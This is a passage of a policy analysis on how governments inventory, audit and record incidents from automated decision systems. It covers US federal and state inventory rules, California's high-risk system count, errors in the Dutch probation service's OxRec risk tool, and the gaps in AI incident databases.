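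OMB's later test resolves only some of the committee's examples. People buy facial recognition software for its AI, so it has no substantial other use and an agency can't exclude it. Excel meets both conditions for exclusion, whether an analyst uses it to add up travel expenses or to score suspects. The better reading is that a model built by an agency's own staff is not "embedded" in Excel, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. But the test is based only on the product, so this remains unsettled.

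### Twenty uses on one form

The rules for the 2025 inventories came closer to the committee's position. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 20 common uses of AI that an agency may report with a single entry each, however many of its offices have them. They include sorting incoming e-mails, using AI tools in word processors, planning routes with map applications, managing cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by facial recognition. Word processors and map applications, which the 2022 law gives as examples of products to leave out, are therefore back in the inventory, though only as single entries. OMB explained that listing every such use separately had become impractical, but that agencies could not omit them entirely.

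A "high-impact" use needs its own entry even if it is one of the 20. M-25-22 defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is the "primary basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to housing, credit or public services. AI embedded in another system also needs an entry, unless it is on the group list or falls under an exclusion for national security or research. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory.

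Agencies must provide details for an individual entry that they can leave out for a grouped use. They must describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its supplier and the date it came into use. If the system is high-impact and already in full use, they must also answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore matters a great deal, and the agency decides this itself. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to sort its e-mails by urgency, and the software puts an appeal against a refused payment at the bottom. If a clerk opens it after the deadline, the applicant may lose the case. But because the AI only ordered the e-mails, the office could argue that the AI's output was not the primary basis for any decision, and report this use on the same line as routine e-mail sorting.

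The US International Trade Commission, which investigates imports and unfair trade, reported only grouped uses. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* has 11 lines. Nine name Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for tasks such as summarising reports, writing code and sorting e-mails. The other two are a news service, Meltwater, and a travel booking system, SAP Concur. The number of licences or users is "1-100" on every line.

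This is more useful than nothing, because OMB could search the returns for agencies to warn if someone found a serious fault in Copilot. But a reader can't tell how many people use it to sort e-mails, or what happens to a message it misfiles.

The commission listed no AI for planning routes, managing cybersecurity or unlocking phones. That may be accurate, but staff could easily overlook these uses, since unlocking a phone by face does not seem like using an AI assistant. OMB's list helps by naming such uses, so an official can answer without first deciding whether they are AI, but someone still has to ask the staff what they do.

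### Exemptions by name in state law

State legislators have dealt with everyday software by listing technologies their laws exclude. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed such a law on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

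The new law defines what it covers mostly by function. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when the output materially influences a decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. A business must then tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

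But the law also exempts 14 technologies by name, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers, web caching and spam filters. A spreadsheet is exempt only if it needs human analysis and does not use machine learning or large language models. Spam filters have no such condition, although many use machine learning. The law therefore does not apply when an employer's filter sends a job application to the spam folder, even though the applicant may lose the job without anyone having read the application. The law probably would apply if a machine-learning model inside a spreadsheet put the same application at the bottom of a list.

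Without the spam exemption, an employer might have to notify everyone who applied by e-mail that a filter would process their message, and applicants would learn very little from notices that common. The exemption is still broader than it needs to be, because it covers a filter no matter how many applications it loses.

Colorado's law handles old systems better than the EU's AI Act does. It applies to decisions made on or after its starting date, so a business can't avoid it by keeping software it bought years earlier. Developers must also tell customers about material updates, which can include changes to a model's parameters or default settings. Retraining that significantly changes a model's outputs would normally count as a material update, whereas the status of retraining under the EU's legacy exemption is unclear.

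California's privacy rules for businesses take another approach to ordinary software. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and their requirements on automated decisions begin a year later, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). Those requirements cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The National Law Review explains that calculators, databases and spreadsheets don't normally count, but can if they take over the decision. An earlier draft of the rules gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis that decides who gets promoted.

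The agency dropped that example from the final text. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that some commenters had feared the draft would cover nearly all common business software, and that the final definition was narrower. But a condition based on replacing people could leave out tools that narrow a person's choices. Suppose a spreadsheet ranks employees with a fixed formula, and a manager considers only the top five for a promotion. The ranking has already excluded everyone else, but the manager still makes a decision, so the company could argue that California's rules don't apply. Colorado's law could also exempt the spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet needs human analysis and uses no machine learning.

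### California's count of zero

In 2023, California also passed an inventory law for its own agencies. The state's Department of Technology must report every year on "high-risk automated decision systems" that agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. It is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's education, employment, health care or treatment in the criminal justice system. The law exempts spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases, among others.

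For its first inventory, the California Department of Technology wrote to 204 state bodies. Its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), gives the number of replies as 198 in most passages and 197 in one. No agency reported a high-risk system.

Reporters at CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government, knew of systems that seemed to qualify. The corrections department used COMPAS, a program that scores people in prison and has faced reports of racial bias. Over the Christmas holidays in 2020, the Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters tools gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

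The employment department's answer is easier to defend than the corrections department's. Agencies had to report systems they had used in the past year, and the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud scores, saying that disclosing its methods could help criminals. There was no such uncertainty about the corrections department's use of COMPAS. The law includes systems that merely assist a decision, and its examples include access to education and health care. This weakens any argument that COMPAS is exempt because it only helps staff plan rehabilitation and does not determine how long anyone stays in prison.

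The agencies also couldn't reasonably have excluded these systems as non-AI, because the definition includes statistical modelling. The department's instructions give a statistical model that helps police identify suspects as an example of a high-risk system. However, agencies that needed help interpreting the law were told to ask their own lawyers.

The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that interpretation was up to the agencies. He said his department might know that an agency had a contract for a system but not whether the agency used it, so "we rely on those departments to accurately report that information up". The report's zero was therefore the number of systems agencies had declared, which the technology department had not checked against the systems in use.

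CalMatters also pointed to an estimate by legislative staff that assessing state systems that make consequential decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the state having no such systems. Porat suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems, but the inventory was supposed to include proposed systems too.

Legislators had wanted the inventory so they could see which systems the state used before regulating them further. In April 2026, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) analysed a bill that would have stopped agencies from refusing a benefit or licence solely because of an automated system's output. The analysis noted the "interesting results" of the inventory and relied on examples from other governments to show why rules were needed.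 The bill died in May. The second inventory did not become public until June, so the latest official count legislators had was still zero, but nothing shows that this contributed to the bill's failure.

### Six systems in use

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* gives the results of the second survey. The department surveyed 182 agencies, mainly because it now counted the California State University as one body instead of counting its campuses separately. It received 175 responses and excused the other seven, some of which another agency's response already covered. Four agencies reported high-risk systems, and six of the systems were in use:

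| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores a person's needs for rehabilitation |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts the risk of a new felony arrest after release |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
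| Turnitin's AI writing detector | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

The state describes the three corrections systems as using questionnaires, statistical scores and fixed calculations, and does not mention machine learning. For Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS), staff conduct a 74-question interview. The program scores six kinds of need, such as substance abuse or lack of stable housing, and recommends a plan. A high score for substance abuse, for example, leads to a referral for treatment. Staff can override the result, and the department periodically pays independent researchers to check how well COMPAS works.

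COMPAS had therefore drawn attention and at least some scrutiny from researchers and journalists before the state left it out of the inventory and reported having no high-risk systems.

The California Static Risk Assessment leaves staff less room to disagree. It uses facts such as age, gender and criminal record to give each person a score from 1 to 5. The department bars anyone who scores 5 from its community re-entry programmes, and they get stricter supervision on parole. The department says it can't change an automated score, so a person who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Because the parole system also uses this score, one wrong entry in a criminal record could raise the score, then the recommended penalty for a parole violation, and later the chance of a recommendation to keep the person on parole.

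At the Employment Development Department, the fraud tool helps staff decide when to ask a claimant for more information. The department says that people review all the tool's output and that claimants can appeal a refusal to a judge. These protections matter, but the 2020 episode shows that a legitimate claimant can go without money before reaching a judge. Colorado's law would probably exclude a similar tool used by an insurer there, because its definition of a consequential decision excludes fraud-prevention technologies.

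### Seven withdrawn entries

Six other agencies at first reported high-risk systems and then withdrew them, seven systems in all. The technology department agreed with every withdrawal and published the agencies' reasons:

| Agency | System | Main reason for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Traffic Mobility Insights | It informs general research, not decisions about individuals |
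| Transportation | Vulnerable Roadside Users | It informs general research, not decisions about individuals |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine | SentinelOne | It is a cybersecurity tool |
| Science Center | Avigilon Control Center | The automated features are switched off |
| Finance | Legislative Bill Analysis | It has no material effect on individuals |
| Rehabilitation | Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | It only compiles data |
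| Health Care Access and Information | Funding Portal | It does not use AI, statistics or data analytics to determine eligibility |

Most of these reasons are plausible, and the Science Center went back to its operations managers to confirm that nobody planned to turn the features on. The transportation department's reason fits a law about decisions on individuals, but it would also exclude a system that harms many people slightly, as navigation apps can when they cause delays.

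The rehabilitation department's explanation that the system only compiles data needs more evidence. The law exempts compilations of data but covers data analytics and statistical modelling, and the system's name contains both "analytics" and "modeling". The name proves little about what the software does, so an outsider would want to see an example of its output before accepting the explanation.

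California's law, like the EU's AI Act, covers systems based partly on the technique they use, so it can leave out a program that only applies fixed rules. To decide whether the law covers the funding portal, the technology department would have to ask the agency how the portal works before asking whom it affects.

The technology department offers guidance and asks questions, but each agency still makes the final decision about what counts, under what the department's report calls the state's "federated governance model". This has produced at least one inconsistency. The report gives tax systems as an example of what falls outside the law's six areas (education, employment, housing, credit, health care and criminal justice). Yet the employment department listed its fraud tool under unemployment insurance, which isn't one of the six either. The law introduces those areas with the word "including",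 so there is a good argument that a tax system with a significant effect on someone also belongs in the inventory.

### How much the questioning explains

New technology explains little of the change from zero to six. The legal definition stayed the same between the surveys. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters report, notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade and that the employment department had used Thomson Reuters' fraud scores in 2020. The second inventory includes two newer systems, both based on generative AI, but neither was in use. One, which checks whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children, was still in development. The university had abandoned the other, a trial system for reviewing job applications.

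California's inventory gives no starting dates for the remaining systems in use, so it can't show how many of them agencies should have reported the first time. The federal inventory has a field for that date in every individual entry. If California's did too, readers could tell a newly installed system from an older one that an agency had only just reported.

According to KPBS, the technology department attributed the higher count to more thorough evaluation, including meetings in which it questioned agencies about their systems. That can explain only part of the increase. The department says it interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, asking whether the automated features were in use, whom they affected and how staff used the output. Such an interview can confirm an entry or lead an agency to withdraw it, but it can't find a system at an agency that reported none.

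So something before or outside those interviews must have changed the agencies' answers. The department also answered questions while agencies were filling in the survey, and it let them add systems after the deadline. CalMatters' May 2025 article on COMPAS and the fraud scores had given both agencies an obvious reason to reconsider. The evidence shows that the corrections department changed its answer about a system it had been using all along, but not how much each of these factors contributed.

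The interviews also didn't examine most of the possible omissions. Of the 175 agencies that responded, 4 reported systems that stayed in the inventory and 6 withdrew theirs. The other 165 reported nothing, and the department describes no interviews to test those answers, so six is best read as a minimum. KPBS notes that the inventory also omits the university's contract for ChatGPT and Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, though a document-drafting tool may not meet the definition. Courts, local governments and the University of California don't have to report at all.

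The department could test the count by choosing some of the 165 agencies at random and comparing their answers with their software contracts. A contract would give an interviewer something specific to ask about, though, as Porat said, it would not prove that the agency used the system. Inspectors could then examine the systems, as auditors in the Netherlands have done with government algorithms.

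## Dutch public algorithms: errors found when someone inspected

In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined a program that probation staff used to estimate whether someone would commit another crime. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, its February 2026 report, states that the program had not produced a correct estimate since its introduction in 2018. Nobody found the errors in the software for seven years, although staff had to use it for every advisory report, judges saw its results, and a law professor had criticised it publicly in 2020.

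### From 13 answers to a percentage

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. All three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it. For each suspect or offender, a probation worker answers 13 questions, including ones on age, sex, income, neighbourhood, drug misuse and time in prison. Each answer has a weight. In the calculation for violent crime, being a woman lowers the score by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117.

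The program adds up the weights and converts the total into probabilities of reoffending within one year and within two. It uses one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. For crime in general, a two-year risk below 30% counts as low, one from 30% to 50% as medium, and anything higher as high. The worker then makes a final judgement, which can differ from the program's result, and advises the prosecutor or judge on conditions such as treatment.

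OxRec is both a fixed formula and a very simple machine-learning model. The researchers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to find the weights that best matched which prisoners reoffended and how soon. After that, the weights stayed the same however many people the Dutch service assessed.

The service argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning, and took no steps to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The inspectorate disagreed, since the Act does not require a system to keep learning, and classed OxRec as high-risk. As an existing system used by a public authority, it would have until August 2030 to comply. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds the inspectorate's view defensible but not certain. People decided which facts OxRec would use and how to combine them, and the data determined only the weights. But that is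 also true of naive Bayes spam filters, which computer scientists call machine learning. Excluding OxRec from the Act would leave out a score that can affect someone's freedom, but including it may also bring in a great deal of everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals.

### Five errors

The inspectorate found three mistakes in the service's software and two problems in how the Dutch version had dropped questions from the Swedish one:

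| Error | Where it arose | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were the wrong way round | Software | Too low for prisoners, too high for others |
| People who had served less than six months counted as non-prisoners | Software | None, while the formulas were the wrong way round |
| The weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Software | Too low for people who misuse drugs |
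| There was no question about severe mental illness | Dutch version | Too low for people with such an illness |
| Everyone got 30.75% of the weight for a migrant background | Dutch version | Wrong for everyone |

The swapped formulas cancelled out the six-month mistake. The software treated someone who had served four months as a non-prisoner, but it applied the prisoner formula to non-prisoners, so this person got the right formula by accident. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

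The small error in the drug weight could change someone's risk category. In Cox regression, a weight *w* multiplies the rate of reoffending by *e* to the power *w*. The correct weight multiplies it by 1.77, and the one in the software by 1.67. Someone whose risk should have been exactly 30% would get about 29%, and be classed as low risk instead of medium.

The figure of 30.75% came from an attempt to avoid discrimination. The service did not want to ask about migrant background, so the developers assigned everyone 30.75%, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. Using an average can work for estimating the overall risk of a large group, but it is wrong for each individual, who either has a migrant background or does not. The inspectorate thought the developers should have recalculated all the weights without that question.

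The Dutch service also defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the Swedish data, so that volunteering or looking after children, for example, counted as having a job. Before launch, the developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for guessing. It also greatly overestimated Dutch people's risk of reoffending, so the developers scaled all the estimates down but kept the Swedish weights.

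### How many people got the wrong category

The service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectorate took all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and compared the software's result with the correct one:

| Type of crime | Right category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
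| Violent crime | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time. The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), put the error rate at about a quarter of recommendations. These figures are not shares of real cases. They come from a simulation that counted every combination of answers once, however rare, so someone with two years in prison counted as much as someone who had never been there.

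This also makes the direction of the errors uncertain. The swap raised the estimates for people who had not been in prison, and the service assesses many suspects who have not been convicted. Overestimates may therefore have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thought the inspectorate had overstated the impact, and told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that a simulation of 100,000 people had found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. Such an average can be small even when individual errors are large, if overestimates cancel out underestimates. In the inspectorate's simulation for crime in general, 75% of the estimates were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. Together, the estimates averaged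 about 2 points too low, but the average size of the errors was about 5 points.

Fazel also pointed out that at most 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness. That limits how many people the missing question affects, but at the service's rate of use, it could still affect up to about 1,300 assessments a year.

### Why nobody caught the errors earlier

Nobody was responsible for the whole calculation. Fazel said OxRec's original developers had no part in building it into the service's software, so the people who knew the formula best never saw the code. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that no single person or committee within the three probation organisations was in charge of the algorithms, and that knowledge about them was scattered.

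The service did not regularly compare OxRec's estimates with whether people reoffended. The test before the launch examined the published formula, so it could not reveal mistakes that programmers made when they copied the formula into software. A later comparison could have revealed them. For example, if 100 prisoners each had an estimated risk of 20% and 30 of them reoffended, the service would have had a reason to check the code. But it would have had to compare prisoners and others separately, because the two effects of the swap could cancel out in a combined total.

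Probation workers had little chance of noticing the errors. They often do not learn whether a client reoffends, and the software did not show them the weights. A training podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that a worker who thought the risk was medium could change their judgement to low if OxRec's result was low but only a point or two from medium. Workers' final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. The other 22%, about 9,600 cases a year, were a possible warning sign, since a reviewer who sorted them by time in prison might have seen a pattern.

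The public criticism in 2020 was about a different problem. The law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity and so lead to ethnic profiling. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked the government about this, and the answers were published in English in Privacy-Web's *Antwoord op vragen over twijfels bij het gebruik van een bepaald risicotaxatie-instrument*. In them, the minister cited research showing that OxRec was as accurate as could be expected of such tools, but that research was about the formula, which was different from what the service was running.

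The service concluded in 2020 that there was no discrimination and took no action. Five years later, the inspectorate found that the service had never met the strict conditions for using neighbourhood and income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both as likely substitutes for ethnicity or nationality. The service had written, as reassurance, that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. This also suggests that it could have dropped the question with little loss of accuracy.

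A programmer could have found the swap without an audit of this size by calculating a made-up prisoner's risk by hand from the published formula and comparing it with the software's result for the same answers. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors.

### Seven months to a pause

The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025. The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At its usual rate, it would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months. The government told parliament that many staff relied on OxRec in their daily work and needed new working arrangements before the service could stop using it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). Faulty infrastructure is often hard to switch off because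 other work depends on it.

Staff now assess the risk without OxRec, and colleagues check their work. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service will verify all the software before it uses the tool again, and will investigate whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

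The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed the advice in past cases, because that advice rested on human judgement. That is probably right, but the service could still find out how many people got the wrong category by running the answers entered into OxRec through the corrected formula, if it still has them. The inspectorate noted that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. Jessica Westerik, director of Reclassering Nederland, one of the three probation organisations, told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that she could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

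### The Court of Audit's wider findings

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and management, checked nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and six failed. This shows that problems were not confined to OxRec or to one office, but nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole government.

For its 2024 study, *Focus op AI bij de Rijksoverheid*, the Court asked organisations which AI systems they used, and 70 organisations reported a total of 433. They had not assessed the risks of over half of these systems, and only 5%, or about 22, were in the government's public algorithm register. The Court also warned that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because high-risk systems face more requirements under the AI Act.

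Like California's inventory, this count depended on what organisations chose to report. An organisation that shared the probation service's view of OxRec would have had no reason to list it as an AI system. The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has also continued to examine individual algorithms. Its audit of the justice ministry for 2025, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, has a section on iTrechter, which the police use.

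### What the register showed

The register has become more complete since the Court's study, at least for the justice ministry. The ministry says its high-risk AI systems and other algorithms with a significant impact have been in the register since the end of 2025. The second category covers algorithms whether or not they are labelled AI, including SCIL, a 14-question test for mild intellectual disability that only adds up points.

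The probation service's entry in the Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, dates from 15 December 2025, five months after the inspectorate's warning. The service described the choice of weights as "scientifically based" and human intervention as always meaningful. It left the field for impact assessments blank and did not mention the errors.

After the pause, the Salvation Army, one of the three probation organisations, changed the status in its Algorithm Register entry to "In development". The entry still did not mention the errors and gave no starting date. A reader could easily have mistaken OxRec for a new project, although it had been in use for almost eight years.

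### What an audit finds, and what it costs

A public register can list hundreds of systems, with the purpose of each and whom to contact. But the owner writes the entry, so it cannot include errors the owner has not found, and it may omit errors the owner knows about. The inspectors compared the code with the published formula and used the code's version history to establish that the mistakes dated from 2018. They learned about the coin by reading the training material and interviewing staff.

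The service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, all of which add up points under rules that people devised. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated each tool's score, but it did not produce the combined score that the manuals require. They also found no evidence that two of the tools had been tested on Dutch offenders. The scores from those two tools may therefore be correctly calculated but poor at predicting reoffending.

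Audits are much slower, however. The inspectorate worked on this one from January to October 2025 and examined four tools in detail. At that rate, a single team would need about 90 years to audit the 433 systems in the Court's count. A register entry costs far less because an official can write it without opening the code, though neither the inspectorate nor the register gives cost figures. An audit also needs an inventory to start from. The inspectors began by asking the service for a list of its algorithms, and it listed seven.

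Some of what an audit finds could go into a register with little extra work. Each entry could give the dates when someone last checked the software against its formula and last compared its predictions with outcomes. For OxRec, the comparison with outcomes would have dated from before the launch, and the date of the software check would probably have been blank.

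## Incident reporting: which failures are recorded as AI failures

Nobody could have reported OxRec's errors to an incident database before 2025, because nobody had found them. Even a failure that millions of people notice can be missing from the records of AI failures if everyone who reports it treats it as an ordinary outage. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, although laws and databases differ on the details. Two public databases try to list such events worldwide, and both rely mainly on news reports.

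### From a news article to an entry

The AI Incident Database is modeled on databases in aviation and computer security, which help people avoid repeating past failures. It covers alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors pick out the distinct incidents.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined how the database works. At the time, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors appear to submit incidents they happened to read about, though some search for incidents or set up alerts.

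The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents at the time. The news-monitoring service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and tags each event with related concepts. The monitor receives only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". Language models then sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports about 1,000 tagged events a day, of which around 10 are incidents or hazards, although a note on the same page gives the second figure as 30.

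The tags matter most for systems that people no longer call AI. If no article about an outage mentions AI, the outage will probably not get a tag, so the language models will never assess it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which an incident can be lost before it enters a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. If a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of getting through each stage and a slow, scattered harm has a 50% chance, the crash has about a 53% chance of reaching the database and the slow harm has less than a 2% chance.

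A dramatic event can be recorded as an AI incident without an obvious AI label. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a transit agency's navigation system that reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, injuring seven people, and a delivery van that got stuck on tidal mud after following GPS directions. Neither incident's title mentions AI, and either system may have been conventional route-planning software. Traffic diverted onto a residential street is much less likely to be recorded, because there is no crash to report.

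### What the counts measure

Studies agree that these databases cover incidents unevenly. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from English-language articles. One prolific contributor often supplies many of the articles about an incident. A contributor reported stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of public interest in it.

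An earlier study by Agarwal and Nene, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), counted incidents by country in another public repository, AIAAIC. The United States accounted for 46.9%, the United Kingdom 6.5% and China 5.9%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

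The editors' own research also affects the totals. About 15 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who compiles the roundups, had searched the local press for older cases. The search made the database less dependent on English-language news, but a tenth of the world's AI incidents did not necessarily happen in Kosovo. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database for policymakers and researchers, so it starts with the same clusters and gaps.

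A database can also count one event more than once. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. Two OECD entries from 3 September 2026, *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* and *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, probably describe the same outage, although the text of the first dates it to June 2024. Conversely, one entry can cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

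Mengesha and colleagues still consider the databases useful as a lower limit, because so much harm goes unreported. They also argue that trends are more reliable than totals, provided the biases stay the same from year to year. But the biases may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists may write less about individual incidents as AI becomes routine. The AI effect could distort safety statistics in this way. If a technology caused 100 incidents every year and the share that reached the database fell from 30% to 15%, the number of entries would halve even though the technology was no safer.

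### The OECD's definition in use

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
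- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is broad, and the monitor's language models apply it inconsistently. In July 2026 they classed a ChatGPT outage with just over 250 reported complaints as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure (the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide*, 2026). In an entry six days later, they judged that another worldwide ChatGPT outage caused no harm under the definition (the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026).

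In 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. The framework is not binding, and according to the paper, countries can use it as a shared approach while adapting it to their own laws. It should make reports from different countries easier to compare, but only after someone has recognised that an AI system was involved.

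The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. That could help capture cases like OxRec, which an inspection uncovered.

### The AI Act's serious-incident duty

The EU's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must promptly notify a national market surveillance authority of any serious incident, as Latham & Watkins explain. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes:

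- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reports, and said the reporting duty would apply from August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Providers will probably have nothing to report before then, even if the article formally took effect in August 2026. The Commission planned to issue its guidance on serious incidents during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

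Providers of bot scoring, trading algorithms, navigation apps and spam filters generally won't have to report a failure under Article 73, even if it affects millions of people, because these systems are not high-risk. Providers of older high-risk systems would presumably not have to report either, because of the legacy exemption.

The public may also learn little from the reports that do arrive. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require authorities to combine or publish them. Outside the EU, they found AI-specific reporting laws only in California and, from 2027, New York. Those laws apply to a few developers of the most advanced models and cover events such as security breaches and catastrophic harm.

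### Reports that start from lost service

Other reporting rules are based on what users lose, regardless of whether the failed system was AI. EU network-security rules require content delivery networks to report a loss of service that is long or widespread enough. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to report major technology incidents, and in the United States, Regulation SCI requires stock exchanges to report system failures.

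ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes statistics on incidents by sector, number of users and duration. It multiplies users by duration, so an outage that affects a million people for three hours counts as three million "user-hours". If an incident affects several sectors, ENISA puts the full figure under each, so adding up the sectors counts some incidents more than once. Readers can use these measures to find the sectors with the most disruption, but not to tell whether a machine-learning model was involved.

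A company's incident report will mention a component that contains a machine-learning model only if the form has a question about such components or the company mentions one when describing the cause. Reporting thresholds don't show which forms have this question, so a regulator that wants the information should start by checking its own form.

### AI failures in Indian telecoms

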